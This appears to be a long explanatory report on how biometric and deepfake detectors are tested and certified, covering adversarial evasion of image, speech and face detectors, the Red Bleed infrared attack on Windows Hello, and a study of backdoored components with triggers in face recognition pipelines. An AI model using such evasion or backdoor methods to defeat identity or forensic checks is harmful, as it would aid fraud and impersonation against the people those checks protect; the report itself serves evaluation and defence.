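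Level numbers from different schemes are easy to confuse. iProov says in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that its product reached both the European High level and Ingenium's Level 4, although the European scheme has only three levels. The company reports that no injection succeeded in 40 days of testing, with a false rejection rate of 1.3%. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%, so the product didn't achieve its result by turning away many ordinary users. But 40 days measures effort and gives no upper bound on the attacks' success rate.

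Demand comes partly from regulation. *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* (July 2025), by the French and German cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI, reports that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, makes testing against CEN/TS 18099 mandatory from the end of 2026. The EUDI Wallet is the EU's planned digital identity app, and a criminal who enrolled under someone else's name could use that identity for many services. Yambay says the deadline is pushing many vendors towards testing. The British government is preparing guidance on injection tests for its own digital identity scheme, according to Allgrove.

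ANSSI and BSI doubt that the standards are ready for this role. They found that laboratories' test specifications were neither widely available nor consistent across Europe, and that unclear wording allowed different interpretations. They want common tests that correspond directly to the highest EU assurance level for digital identities. Until those exist, two High certificates from different laboratories may be based on quite different amounts of evidence.

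The two agencies also point out that an attacker can inject a false video of the identity document, not only of the face. CEN/TS 18099 covers only the biometric part, and the agencies found no standard for testing the document check. They recommend reading the document's chip electronically where national law allows it. In the bank's online check, a product could resist every injected face and still match the attacker's own face to his photograph on a forged document.

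## Testing forensic detectors

Forged identity documents, doctored photographs and cloned voices usually reach a forensic detector as finished files. The forger can spend weeks on one item, test it on every freely downloadable detector, and submit only the version that best evades them. Sometimes the forger doesn't need to alter the item at all. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) considers a social network that catches 90% of generated portraits. Someone who needs any believable face for a fake profile would get one through after ten uploads on average.

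Files also change before they reach the investigator. Messaging apps and social networks shrink and recompress pictures, which smooths away the faint pixel patterns that many detectors rely on. According to Carlini and Farid, this often lowers the share of fakes a detector catches by more than ten percentage points. Processing can also undo an attack, as when Carlini and Farid saved their pictures as PNG files and the smallest perturbations disappeared because the format rounds colour values to whole numbers. A test result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states how each file was processed before and after the attack.

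A forensic detector's score goes to a journalist, an investigator or a court, who weigh it with other evidence, whereas a passport gate either opens or stays shut. Calling a genuine recording fake can do as much harm as missing a forgery, because it gives a guilty person an excuse. Investigators may also have more time than a gate check allows. Carlini and Farid argue that the forger has the advantage over hours or days, because he can adapt his work to a known detector. Over months or years, investigators learn his methods and can re-examine old files. That is too late for a false news picture, which most people will have seen within hours.

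### The first warnings

Carlini and Farid mainly attacked one detector, trained on pictures from a single image generator, that also recognised pictures from ten others, even after compression and blurring. Carlini and Farid measured its performance with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate fakes as more authentic than real pictures.

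| Attack | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible change to the pixels | Full | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| One visible pattern covering 1% of every picture | Full | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| Altered low-level features inside the generator | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Smallest possible change, computed on a substitute | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The last row is the most realistic case. The substitute was a simpler detector that Carlini and Farid trained themselves, and its AUC was only 0.85, so a forger can use a weak detector to defeat a better one.

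The attack also worked in reverse, making half the real pictures look fake when just under 7% of the pixels were changed. Changing 1% was enough to make half the fakes pass as real. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could therefore circulate a slightly altered copy that detectors label as fake.

These detectors and generators are now old. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) summarises what followed, including attacks on video detectors that still worked after common video compression. Later studies have tested whether newer detectors do better, but their figures combine failures on kinds of fakes missing from the detector's training data with failures on files altered to defeat it.

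### Unfamiliar media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of media that people came across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. The items came from social networks and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

Seven people labelled the items by tracing the original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and they excluded any item they could not settle. The team leader checked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 7% to 9% of them, mostly about whether an item was clear enough to label. They disagreed about whether an item was real or fake for 2.1% of the checked videos and a smaller share of the checked audio and images.

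Chandra and colleagues then tested nine published detectors, three for each medium. They also retrained each one on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest. Finally, they tested 22 commercial models, whose names they withheld. The table gives AUC values:

| Medium | Detectors' original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
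| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

The published detectors did little better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their figures for the three video detectors give about 41%. Even the larger percentages understate the loss, because guessing already scores 0.5. An image detector that falls from 0.98 to 0.53 has lost nearly all of its ability to tell real from fake.

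Retraining helped the audio detectors most, which suggests that much of their problem was unfamiliarity with newer fakes. A developer can reduce this by training on newer examples. The best commercial image model classified 82% of images correctly. Almost all the images it labelled fake were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

Some of these results are probably too favourable. Chandra and colleagues left a file out of a detector's score if the detector could not process it, for example because it found no face. In doubtful cases, they labelled a voice fake only if it had audible signs of manipulation and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake, which favours commercial detectors. However, people mostly submit media that they find hard to judge, so the collection is likely to be harder to classify than typical posts.

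As far as anyone knows, the people who made these fakes were not trying to beat these particular detectors, but a forger's intent isn't always clear. Background music lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by 18 percentage points and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26 points. A forger might add music to hide flaws in a cloned voice, or because the video needed a soundtrack.

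### Deliberate attacks on image detectors

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a fixed suite of attacks on detectors of generated images. They generated four counterparts for each of 4,800 photographs, giving 24,000 pictures including the originals. They then computed changes to fool seven detectors at once, using three attack methods and three limits on the size of the changes, which produced 216,000 altered pictures.

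Several published detectors did so badly on unaltered but unfamiliar pictures that they had little accuracy left for an attack to reduce, so Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of them before running the attacks. The AUC values for those four show the effects of both unfamiliar pictures and attacks. The attacks changed no colour value by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Detector | As published, no attack | Retrained, no attack | Attack computed on the six others | Attack with full access |
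|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (2020) | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Corvi (2023) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Ojha (2023) | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Cavia (2024) | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The first row shows the detector design that Carlini and Farid attacked in 2020. Retraining made it almost perfect on unaltered pictures, but an attacker could still reverse its answers completely. A developer can therefore report an excellent score by improving accuracy on unaltered pictures, without addressing the detector's vulnerability to attack.

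Attacks computed on a single detector transferred mostly to detectors of similar design. Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and a change that fooled one of them usually fooled the other two but barely affected the Wang and Corvi detectors. Attacking six detectors together meant the attacker didn't have to guess the target's design. Random noise within the same limits lowered the AUC by at most 16% on average, so ordinary damage to the picture can't explain the results.

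Eddoubi and colleagues also ran the finished suite on five detectors that other teams had trained and that had played no part in computing the attacks:

| Detector | Unaltered | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

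Of the five detectors, DDA performed best on unaltered images, but three of the others beat it at every level of attack, so results on unaltered images alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a robust detector.

The study calls the percentage fall in AUC an "attack success rate", although it isn't the share of attempts that succeed. The suite alters the generated pictures and also alters real photographs to make them look fake. A typical forger alters only his own fakes, so the AUC against him would probably be higher than in the table. The larger changes may be visible. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the altered pictures scored 0.85 on average at the smallest limit and 0.47 at the largest, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that people would miss the changes.

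Two commercial services did poorly in a very small trial with 50 fakes. Sightengine detected 33 of them before the attack and none afterwards, which puts the 95% upper bound on its true detection rate under attack at about 6%. Hive detected 30 before and 22 afterwards. Even before the attack, both missed more than a third of the fakes, though they correctly classified all 50 real pictures.

Recompression weakened the attack but did not make the detectors reliable. At the middle limit, the transferred attack cut the AUC of the CLIP-based detectors by 87% to 98%, or by 45% to 67% after JPEG compression. The second range compares compressed attacks with uncompressed originals, so compression itself may account for part of the remaining loss. The attackers had also not tried to make the attack survive compression. Two newer collections that Eddoubi and colleagues mention cover ordinary processing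 but not deliberate attacks. TrueFake contains fakes shared through Facebook, X and Telegram, and QuAD covers repeated recompression and resizing.

Eddoubi and colleagues say that their suite, like any fixed suite, can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that a detector is robust. All seven detectors had an AUC of 0.05 or less when the attacker had full access.

### Synthetic speech

Shared contests for testing detectors began earlier for speech than for images. The speech series is called ASVspoof (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification). Its early tests did not predict how well detectors would perform on later fakes. The three audio detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on data from the 2019 contest but no more than 0.58 on recordings from 2024.

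*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest edition of the contest, which uses crowdsourced speech from many people in varied surroundings. Earlier editions had fewer speakers and cleaner recordings. Volunteers also supplied the attacks and tested them on stand-in detectors like those contestants might build. This gives the fakes some of the advantage that a forger with time and free software would have.

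The ASVspoof contest divided its attacks so that the final test contained new ones. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the training data contains speech from eight text-to-speech systems. The development data uses five more, plus three systems that convert one person's voice into another's. The evaluation data has sixteen attacks of both kinds, some with adversarial perturbations, which the contest had not used before. The organisers also compressed real and fake recordings in various audio formats to imitate telephone lines and stored files.

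Seven of the sixteen attacks were adversarial. They applied computed filters to synthetic speech, some aimed at the detector and others at the matcher that compares speakers. The organisers finalised all seven before seeing the contestants' systems, so these were transfer attacks.

The contest had two tracks, one for detectors alone and one for complete systems that must reject both fakes and other people's real voices. Each track had two conditions. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the contest's own data. In the open condition, they could add other data and large pretrained speech models, as long as these did not overlap with the test material.

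The organisers ranked detectors by cost instead of counting all errors equally. They assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording. If R is the share of genuine recordings rejected and A the share of fakes accepted, the expected cost is 0.95 · R + 0.05 · 10 · A. A system that accepts everything has a cost of 0.5, and dividing by this figure gives

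DCF = 1.9 · R + A

A detector with a detection cost function (DCF) of 1 is no more useful than no detector. One that rejects 4% of genuine recordings and accepts 10% of fakes has a DCF of 0.176. The ranking used each detector's minimum DCF, calculated at the threshold that worked best on the test data. In real use, someone has to set the threshold beforehand, so the actual DCF is usually higher.

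For complete systems, the cost has a third term for accepting a real voice that belongs to someone else. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) introduced an earlier measure, the tandem detection cost function, for a detector and a matcher that run in sequence. Under both measures, a detector gains little by stopping fakes that the matcher would have rejected anyway, as in the bank app's seven near misses.

The organisers' two baseline detectors performed poorly against the attacks, with equal error rates of 36% and 29%. Contestants did much better, especially in the open condition, which allowed outside data. The USTC-KXDIGIT team reported equal error rates of 14.3% in the closed condition and 2.6% in the open one, with minimum costs of 0.39 and 0.075. The gap suggests that training on a wider range of speech helps a great deal in recognising unfamiliar fakes. The results don't show how well the open-condition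 system would detect an attack computed on the pretrained model it uses, and such models are often free to download.

### Morphed portraits and false documents

The fakes in identity documents are often harder to catch because the forger needs only a small change. Face morphs, for example, let two people share one passport. NIST runs a continuing evaluation that tests developers' morph detectors on two tasks. In single-image detection, the software has only the suspect portrait, as in a passport office. In differential detection, it also has a trusted photograph of the person, such as one taken at the border.

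NIST's guidelines of August 2025 summarise the results at a false detection rate of 1%. The best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs when they had been trained on morphs from the same software, but the rate could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors were more consistent, catching 72% to 90% across different morphing software.

This drop again comes from unfamiliar material, not from an attack on the detector. Printing and scanning the portrait, as some countries' application procedures require, can hide more traces of the forgery. A forger who knows this has a reason to apply on paper, which takes no special skill.

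Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce many false alarms in a passport office. Suppose the office receives a million portraits a year, 100 of them morphs, and the software catches 40% of the morphs. Staff would have to examine about 10,000 alarms to find 40 morphs. Differential detection at the border would find more morphs, but only after the office had issued the passports.

Detectors for whole documents have had less public testing. The US Department of Homeland Security is extending its remote identity tests to AI-generated documents and deepfakes, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). The department does not appear to have published the protocol yet.

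### Altered fingerprints

A person who cuts, burns or surgically rearranges their fingertips is a concealer. Detectors of silicone or gelatin don't work on these prints because they come from a living finger. Researchers instead look for ridge patterns that are unlikely to occur naturally, such as abrupt changes of direction along a scar or ridge endings crowded into one area.

Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues, in *Altered Fingerprints* (2018), trained neural networks to find altered areas in fingerprints. They used 4,815 altered prints from law enforcement files and as many normal ones. Their system detected 99.2% of the altered prints and wrongly flagged 2% of the normal ones. Because real examples are scarce, they also trained a generative model to produce artificial altered prints.

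The detection rate is impressive, but the altered prints came from only 270 people, about 18 prints each. Someone who has all ten fingers altered in one operation will probably have similar scars on each, so the 4,815 prints are weaker evidence than the same number from different people would be. The normal prints may also have been easier to tell from altered ones than those of builders or burn victims, whose damage is accidental. If one traveller in 10,000 had altered prints, a 2% false alarm rate would mean about 200 innocent people flagged for every real case. That is acceptable if an officer checks again and compares the undamaged fingers, but not if the flag alone leads to a refusal.

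No one in this study tried to defeat the detector. An attacker could presumably ask a surgeon for an alteration that leaves the ridges flowing more naturally. Testing the detector against such alterations would require simulated prints, since no volunteer would agree to the operation.

### How strong is the evidence?

The border example shows why a detector's error rates do not tell a court how likely it is that an item is fake. Forensic scientists in many fields instead report a likelihood ratio:

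LR = P(evidence | first hypothesis) / P(evidence | second hypothesis)

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a finding would be under each of two explanations. Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. A speech detector with an equal error rate of 2.6% flags 97.4% of fakes and 2.6% of genuine recordings, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 37 in favour of "fake". If one call in 1,000 to a bank is fake, a flag raises the odds from 1 in 999 to about 37 in 999, a probability of less than 4%. If an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a recording is fake, the same flag raises the probability to 97%.

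The expert reports the ratio and leaves the prior odds to the court, which knows the rest of the case. This works only if the ratios are the right size. Two systems may rank recordings equally well, yet one reports ratios of 10 where the other reports 10,000.

The usual measure of this is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, which Brümmer and du Preez introduced for speaker recognition in 2006. If a tester has N₁ comparisons where the first hypothesis is true and N₂ where the second is true, then

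Cllr = ½ · [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N₂) Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

The first sum covers the N₁ comparisons and penalises low ratios, and the second covers the N₂ comparisons and penalises high ones. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A system that always outputs a ratio of 1 provides no useful information and has a Cllr of exactly 1, and using a system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than using none.

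In a hypothetical test, the software being tested compares the voice in a threatening message with a suspect's voice. The first hypothesis is that the suspect spoke the message, and the second is that someone else did.

| Who is speaking | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|
| The suspect | 100, 50, 20, 10 |
| Someone else | 1/100, 1/50, 1/20, 1/10 |

All eight ratios favor the correct answer, and Cllr is 0.06. Suppose the last "someone else" recording is a clone of the suspect's voice, made to frame him, and the software reports a ratio of 1,000 instead of 1/10. It is still right in seven of eight cases, or 88%, but Cllr rises to 1.29, which is worse than if it had reported a ratio of 1 for every recording. With a smaller error, such as a ratio of 2, accuracy would still be 88%, but Cllr would be 0.24.

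The software may be working correctly. It compares how well the recording matches the suspect's voice with how well it matches a random stranger's, and a good clone matches the suspect's better. The error is in the second hypothesis, which leaves out the clone. Suppose that before hearing the recording, the court thinks there is a 1% chance that the suspect made the call and a 99% chance that someone else did, speaking naturally. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that the suspect made the call to 91%. If the court also allows a 1% chance that someone cloned his voice, and the clone sounds just like him, the same evidence raises it to only 48%.

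An examiner can add a detector for synthetic speech, but an attack may mislead that too. Carlini and Farid give a real example with a picture. An American teenager had invented a candidate for Congress and used a generated portrait for the candidate's Twitter profile. A detector rated the portrait 87% likely to be fake. After an alteration that people could hardly see, it rated the portrait 99% likely to be real. If those percentages were well calibrated for an even mix of real and fake pictures, they would correspond to likelihood ratios of about 7 in favor of "fake" and 99 in favor of "real". The attack thus produced stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion than the detector had originally given for the right one.

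An ordinary Cllr test would not reveal this, because it contains no attacks. Mixing in a few attacks helps little, because the result has the same drawback as any average over species. Testers should report Cllr separately for ordinary material and for each kind of attack, along with the largest misleading likelihood ratio observed. An examiner could then say that a ratio of 1,000 holds for unaltered recordings, and that voice clones have produced ratios just as high.

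### The British evaluation framework

Police forces that buy detectors have had few independent figures to go by. In Biometric Update's *AI deepfakes push biometric industry toward measurable assurance*, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium says that every vendor he has spoken to claimed 99.9% accuracy. The British government announced on 5 February 2026, in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, that it would work with Microsoft, other companies and academics on a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors of all types. It plans to test leading products against sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation, find out what they miss, and then tell industry what standard of detection it expects.

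Two weeks later, the government case study *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* said the Home Office had already launched the framework with several other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for AI, but that results would come "once complete". In May, Biometric Update described Britain as only "set to" develop and implement the framework. As of early October 2026, the government does not appear to have published a test protocol, a list of products or any error rates.

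The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest, is the part that has taken place. It combined benchmark tests with a live event in January 2026, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Over four days, more than 350 people, including staff from Interpol and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, had to tell real, fake and partly manipulated recordings apart under time pressure. The scenarios included identifying victims, protecting elections and spotting fraudulent documents. In *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, the government describes similar work it funded in 2024.

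Partly manipulated media are good test material because Chandra and colleagues found that video detectors did much worse when only some of the faces in a video were fake. The live event also tested people together with their tools, which is closer to an investigator's work than scoring files with a detector alone.

The government calls the framework a world first, though ASVspoof and NIST have long run common tests for speech and morphs. The framework would be new in combining sound, pictures and video in a single programme whose results lead to requirements for industry. The government promises tests against "real world threats", but the official descriptions do not mention files altered to defeat a detector. If the framework leaves those out, it will measure how products handle unfamiliar media, and a product that meets the new standard could still fail on them as completely as the retrained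 detectors in RAID.

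## What a passed test can certify

At the end of December 2025, the test laboratory iBeta wrote a pass letter for Iris ID, a company that sells iris and face recognition. In the letter Borgstrom (2025), the laboratory's director of biometrics, reports that none of 750 presentation attacks got past version 2.5.3 of the company's face attack detector. An airport or a bank that reads the letter wants to know something broader, which is whether it can rely on the product. To get from the test result to that conclusion, the buyer has to assume four things:

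- The attacks in the test cover the attacks that matter.
- The testers tried as hard as real attackers will.
- The product in use is the same as the product in the test.
- The threats stay the same after the test.

Borgstrom discloses several limits. The testers used five species of attack with 150 attempts each, stayed at the second of three difficulty levels, and had at most 24 hours per species. They ran the detector on one model of device through a demonstration app on a Windows 11 computer. The letter gives no expiry date.

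### Attacks missing from the list

A good result on familiar attack species may not carry over to others. Researchers check this by withholding a species from training, as in Protocol 3 of the UniAttackData+ library.

In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) adapted five large general-purpose vision models for iris recognition, to tell genuine eyes from attacks, using 81,024 near-infrared images. The images included patterned contact lenses, paper prints and synthetic irises, as well as diseased eyes, which are not attacks but can look abnormal to a detector. In each run, they left one of these four categories out of training. When they left out patterned lenses, the equal error rate was typically close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With the threshold set to let through 5% of these attacks, the detectors often rejected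 more than 84% of genuine eyes.

The same models performed much better when the dataset was new but the kinds of attack were familiar. On one such dataset, two of them had equal error rates of 3.1% and 7.3%. Light retraining cut the 7.3% to 1.8%, but similar retraining raised another model's error in detecting unfamiliar synthetic irises from 45% to 50%. A buyer who saw only the new-dataset results could easily believe that the detector also handles unfamiliar attacks.

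Some of the failure may have come from unfamiliar eyes, because when Anand and colleagues left out a category, they also left out the genuine images that went with it. The models were also research adaptations, not finished products.

Results for faces are more mixed. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, bought 28 stretchy masks printed with photographs of faces from a seller on Etsy. They tried the masks on five published detectors, none of which had trained on this kind of mask. The table gives equal error rates when people wore the masks over the face or on the back of the head:

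| Detector | Over the face | Back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 28.4% |

Each figure is an average over four versions of the detector, each trained on a different combination of public datasets. For GACD the standard deviation was larger than the average, so some versions must have worked far better than others. The choice of training data mattered at least as much as the method.

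Newer detectors do better still on unfamiliar face attacks. *CPG-PAD* (2026) cut the average of the two error rates from 3.03% to 1.02%, although it still rejected 6.65% of ordinary users when it let through 1 attack in 100. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports an average error of 3.36% on the same dataset, with a standard deviation across attack categories of 4.28 percentage points. An attacker would look for the categories with the highest error. The dataset is also public, so researchers can keep adjusting a method until it scores well on the "unseen" attacks, which are new only to the detector.

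*Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) trains a model only on images of genuine irises. The model reconstructs each image, and a large error suggests an attack. Training therefore requires no list of attacks, but a laboratory still needs one to test the detector.

Fingerprint detectors have the same difficulty. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the organisers supplied no training data, so the teams had to choose their own. Some attacks used fake fingers made from marks left on phone screens, and the detectors often accepted more than half of these fakes when they were made from certain materials. Orrù and colleagues call generalisation to unknown attacks an open problem.

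Error rates on unfamiliar species range from 1% to 50%, so a pass on five species is weak evidence about a sixth, though somewhat better if the sixth closely resembles one of the five.

### An attack that nobody expected

Test designers can also leave out an attack because they think it is impossible. Many face recognition cameras work in near-infrared light, which ordinary screens do not emit in a useful way, so manufacturers and researchers widely believed that nobody could fool such a camera by playing a video on a screen.

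Hu, Wang and Chang (2025), in *Red Bleed*, showed that the assumption was false. They built a display that a near-infrared camera can detect, for less than $400. They tested it on Windows Hello, the face log-in in Microsoft's operating system, with camera modules from Dell, HP and Lenovo. At the default settings, the attack succeeded against all 22 volunteers.

This attack needed an infrared video of the victim, which is harder to obtain than a photograph from social media. Hu and colleagues therefore also generated infrared videos from ordinary ones. The attack worked in 97.7% of attempts on the HP module when the generator had nine matched pairs of ordinary and infrared pictures of each victim to learn from, and in 61% when it had one pair. All the failures in the nine-pair test came from one volunteer, for whom the attack worked half the time. They suspect this was because he was a white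 American and the generator had learned almost entirely from Asian faces.

A laboratory could have held ordinary tablets up to these cameras thousands of times without a successful attack. The upper bound on the success rate for ordinary tablets would then have been tiny, but it would not have applied to a different kind of screen.

### Effort inside and outside the laboratory

Hu and colleagues found this weakness by accident while studying a defence against three-dimensional fakes. A laboratory cannot plan such a discovery, especially with 24 hours for each species.

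Attackers also outnumber testers. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 50 chance of finding a certain weakness in the time available. If 100 criminal groups each make a similar effort, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 87% (1 − 0.98^100). The others can then buy or copy the method. Ratings of attack potential allow for this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, but a laboratory can only rate attacks it knows about.

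Laboratory testers have some advantages over real attackers. Borgstrom notes that iBeta's volunteers were willing to provide any sample the testers wanted, including high-quality pictures of their faces. A thief usually has to use whatever he can find. The testers could also keep trying for a day, whereas a bank might lock the account after three attempts. A laboratory may therefore overestimate the danger from a known attack, though it may also miss an unknown one completely.

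### Settings, light and cameras

The Red Bleed attack failed when Hu and colleagues switched on a Windows option called enhanced anti-spoofing, which uses the colour camera as well as the infrared one. A laboratory that tested with the option on would have been right to pass the product against this attack, but everyone who kept the default setting would still have been exposed.

Conditions of use matter too. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial attack detectors on selfies from 634 paid volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set up their detectors to reject about 1% of ordinary users. The test counted a detector as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. The last column gives a statistical model's estimate for a typical detector:

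| How people took the selfie | Acceptable detectors | Typical BPCER |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Office light, automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One detector rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone, 38% of those using a Google phone and 4% of those using a Samsung.

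This study included no attacks, so it does not show that any detector became easier to fool. But an operator whose customers cannot log in at night has a strong reason to relax the threshold, which would let in more attacks than the laboratory measured. To judge a certificate, the buyer needs to know the lighting, phones and threshold used in the test, and has to keep to them for the result to apply.

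A new camera can have a similar effect. One detector in the LivDet2025 contest, which worked on phone photographs of fingers, was at least 95% accurate on iPhone and Samsung pictures but only 56% accurate on pictures from a Huawei phone. Its developer had trained it on the other phones but not the Huawei.

### One compromised component

Developers often build products from models and training data that other companies supply. A supplier, or someone who tampers with the data, can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

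In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested how one such model affects complete face recognition systems, each with a model to find the face, an attack detector and a feature extractor. The study covered 20 combinations of models and 15 attack scenarios. In most scenarios, an accomplice enrols while showing the trigger, and the attacker later shows the same trigger to pass as the accomplice.

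The measure of success is a product:

survival rate = share of faces found × share accepted as live × share matched

In the worst case for one system, the backdoor was in the model that finds faces. This model located 97.4% of the faces with the trigger but misplaced the eyes and mouth, so the next two models received badly distorted pictures. The attack detector accepted 97.6% of these as live, and the extractor matched two different people in 98.3% of the resulting pairs. The survival rate was therefore 93.4%, although neither the attack detector nor the extractor contained a backdoor. On ordinary pictures, all three models performed almost exactly as in the clean system.

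Testing the compromised model alone could also exaggerate the danger. When Le Roux and colleagues tested one backdoored attack detector on its own, it accepted every fake that carried the trigger. In the complete system, the attack's survival rate was 0.2%, probably because cropping and aligning the face damaged the trigger.

These were research models, and the attack generally needs both influence over the training and an inside accomplice. It was also less reliable with a physical trigger. In a trial with ten people, about 70% of attempts succeeded when both pictures were taken on the same day, and about 20% when they were taken on different days.

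Even so, the study points to a gap that more attack attempts will not close, because a tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger has almost no chance of finding it. A backdoored product could therefore pass every test of masks and screens. Evidence that a product has no backdoor has to come from the developer, who knows where the models and data came from. Le Roux and colleagues also tried a defence that removes the ten identities a network learns fastest during training, since a planted identity tends to be among them. It stopped the backdoor in all five extractors they tried, but only whoever trains the model can use it.

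### After the test date

Microsoft released a fix for Red Bleed on 8 April 2025, about six months after Hu and colleagues reported it. Slashdot's *Windows Hello Face Unlock No Longer Works in the Dark* (2025) reports that Windows now also requires the colour camera to see the face, so face login no longer works without visible light. A test report from March 2025 would now be wrong in two ways, because the product resists an attack that used to work and rejects users in the dark whom it used to accept. Computers without the update still behave as before.

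In August 2025, two researchers at a security conference presented another attack on the business version of Windows Hello. According to Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business*, the attack interfered with the software behind the camera and could make the computer accept any face or fingerprint. The April fix concerned what the cameras see, so it probably would not stop this attack.

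Iris detection gives an older example of how quickly a good score can become outdated. In the LivDet-Iris contests, the best entry accepted 14.7% of attacks in 2017 and 59.1% in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Competition results show iris biometric liveness detection a work in progress* (2020). The 2020 organisers had stopped providing official training data and used different test material, so the detectors had presumably not become worse. Anand and colleagues' results suggest that the problem remains for unfamiliar attacks.

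### Who pays and who publishes

The vendor usually pays the laboratory, and often decides which results become public. Borgstrom writes that iBeta tested to the level of attack specified in the contract. His letter reports that 0% of attacks were accepted, but refers readers to the final report for the share of ordinary users rejected. That share matters because iBeta counted "Undecided" as a failed attack, so a detector that answered "Undecided" to everyone would also score 0%.

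Publishing only some results can mislead readers even if every test is honest. In the earlier example of FIDO's limits, a product that accepts 4% of attacks from every species has a 57% chance of staying within the limit for all of them. If a vendor could take that test three times with the same product and publish only a pass, it would have a 92% chance of getting one (1 − 0.43³). Nothing suggests that Iris ID did this, but readers of a pass letter normally can't tell how many attempts came before it.

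Howard and colleagues point out that vendors can also prepare for a known test, for example by training on public datasets. Training on known attacks is a sensible way to stop them, but the score can mislead a buyer who treats it as evidence about other attacks.

A laboratory that fails too many customers may lose business to a more lenient one. But its passes are worth paying for only as long as buyers trust them, so it also has a commercial reason to be strict. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether buyers can see enough of the reports to tell strict laboratories from lenient ones.

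### How to get better evidence

Accreditation is the usual answer to doubts about a laboratory. iBeta is accredited by NVLAP, a programme run by NIST, which means that an outside body has checked whether it is competent to run this kind of test. This makes careless or invented results less likely, but it does not show that the five species tested represent all others, or that a system that passed at Level 2 would pass at Level 3.

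Withholding the test attacks from developers is a more direct way to limit how well they can prepare for them. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020) explains that competitors received only a brief description of the attack types, and that the organisers ran every evaluation. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) reports that an earlier contest divided its test into known and unknown samples, and that the unknown ones were far harder to detect. A certification scheme could publish a product's detection rates for known and unknown samples separately. Buyers could then treat a large difference as a warning that the product had been fitted to the known attacks.

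Regular retesting can reveal whether an update has weakened a product and whether it withstands new attacks. In a discussion organised by Biometric Update, vendors, a laboratory and an analyst all recommended products that have been independently tested more than once. The advice is sound, although they have an interest in selling or promoting such tests. They also warned that buyers have no trusted ranking of defences against injection attacks to consult. Retests are most useful when the laboratory adds new attacks each time, because repeating the old ones mainly checks that an update has broken nothing.

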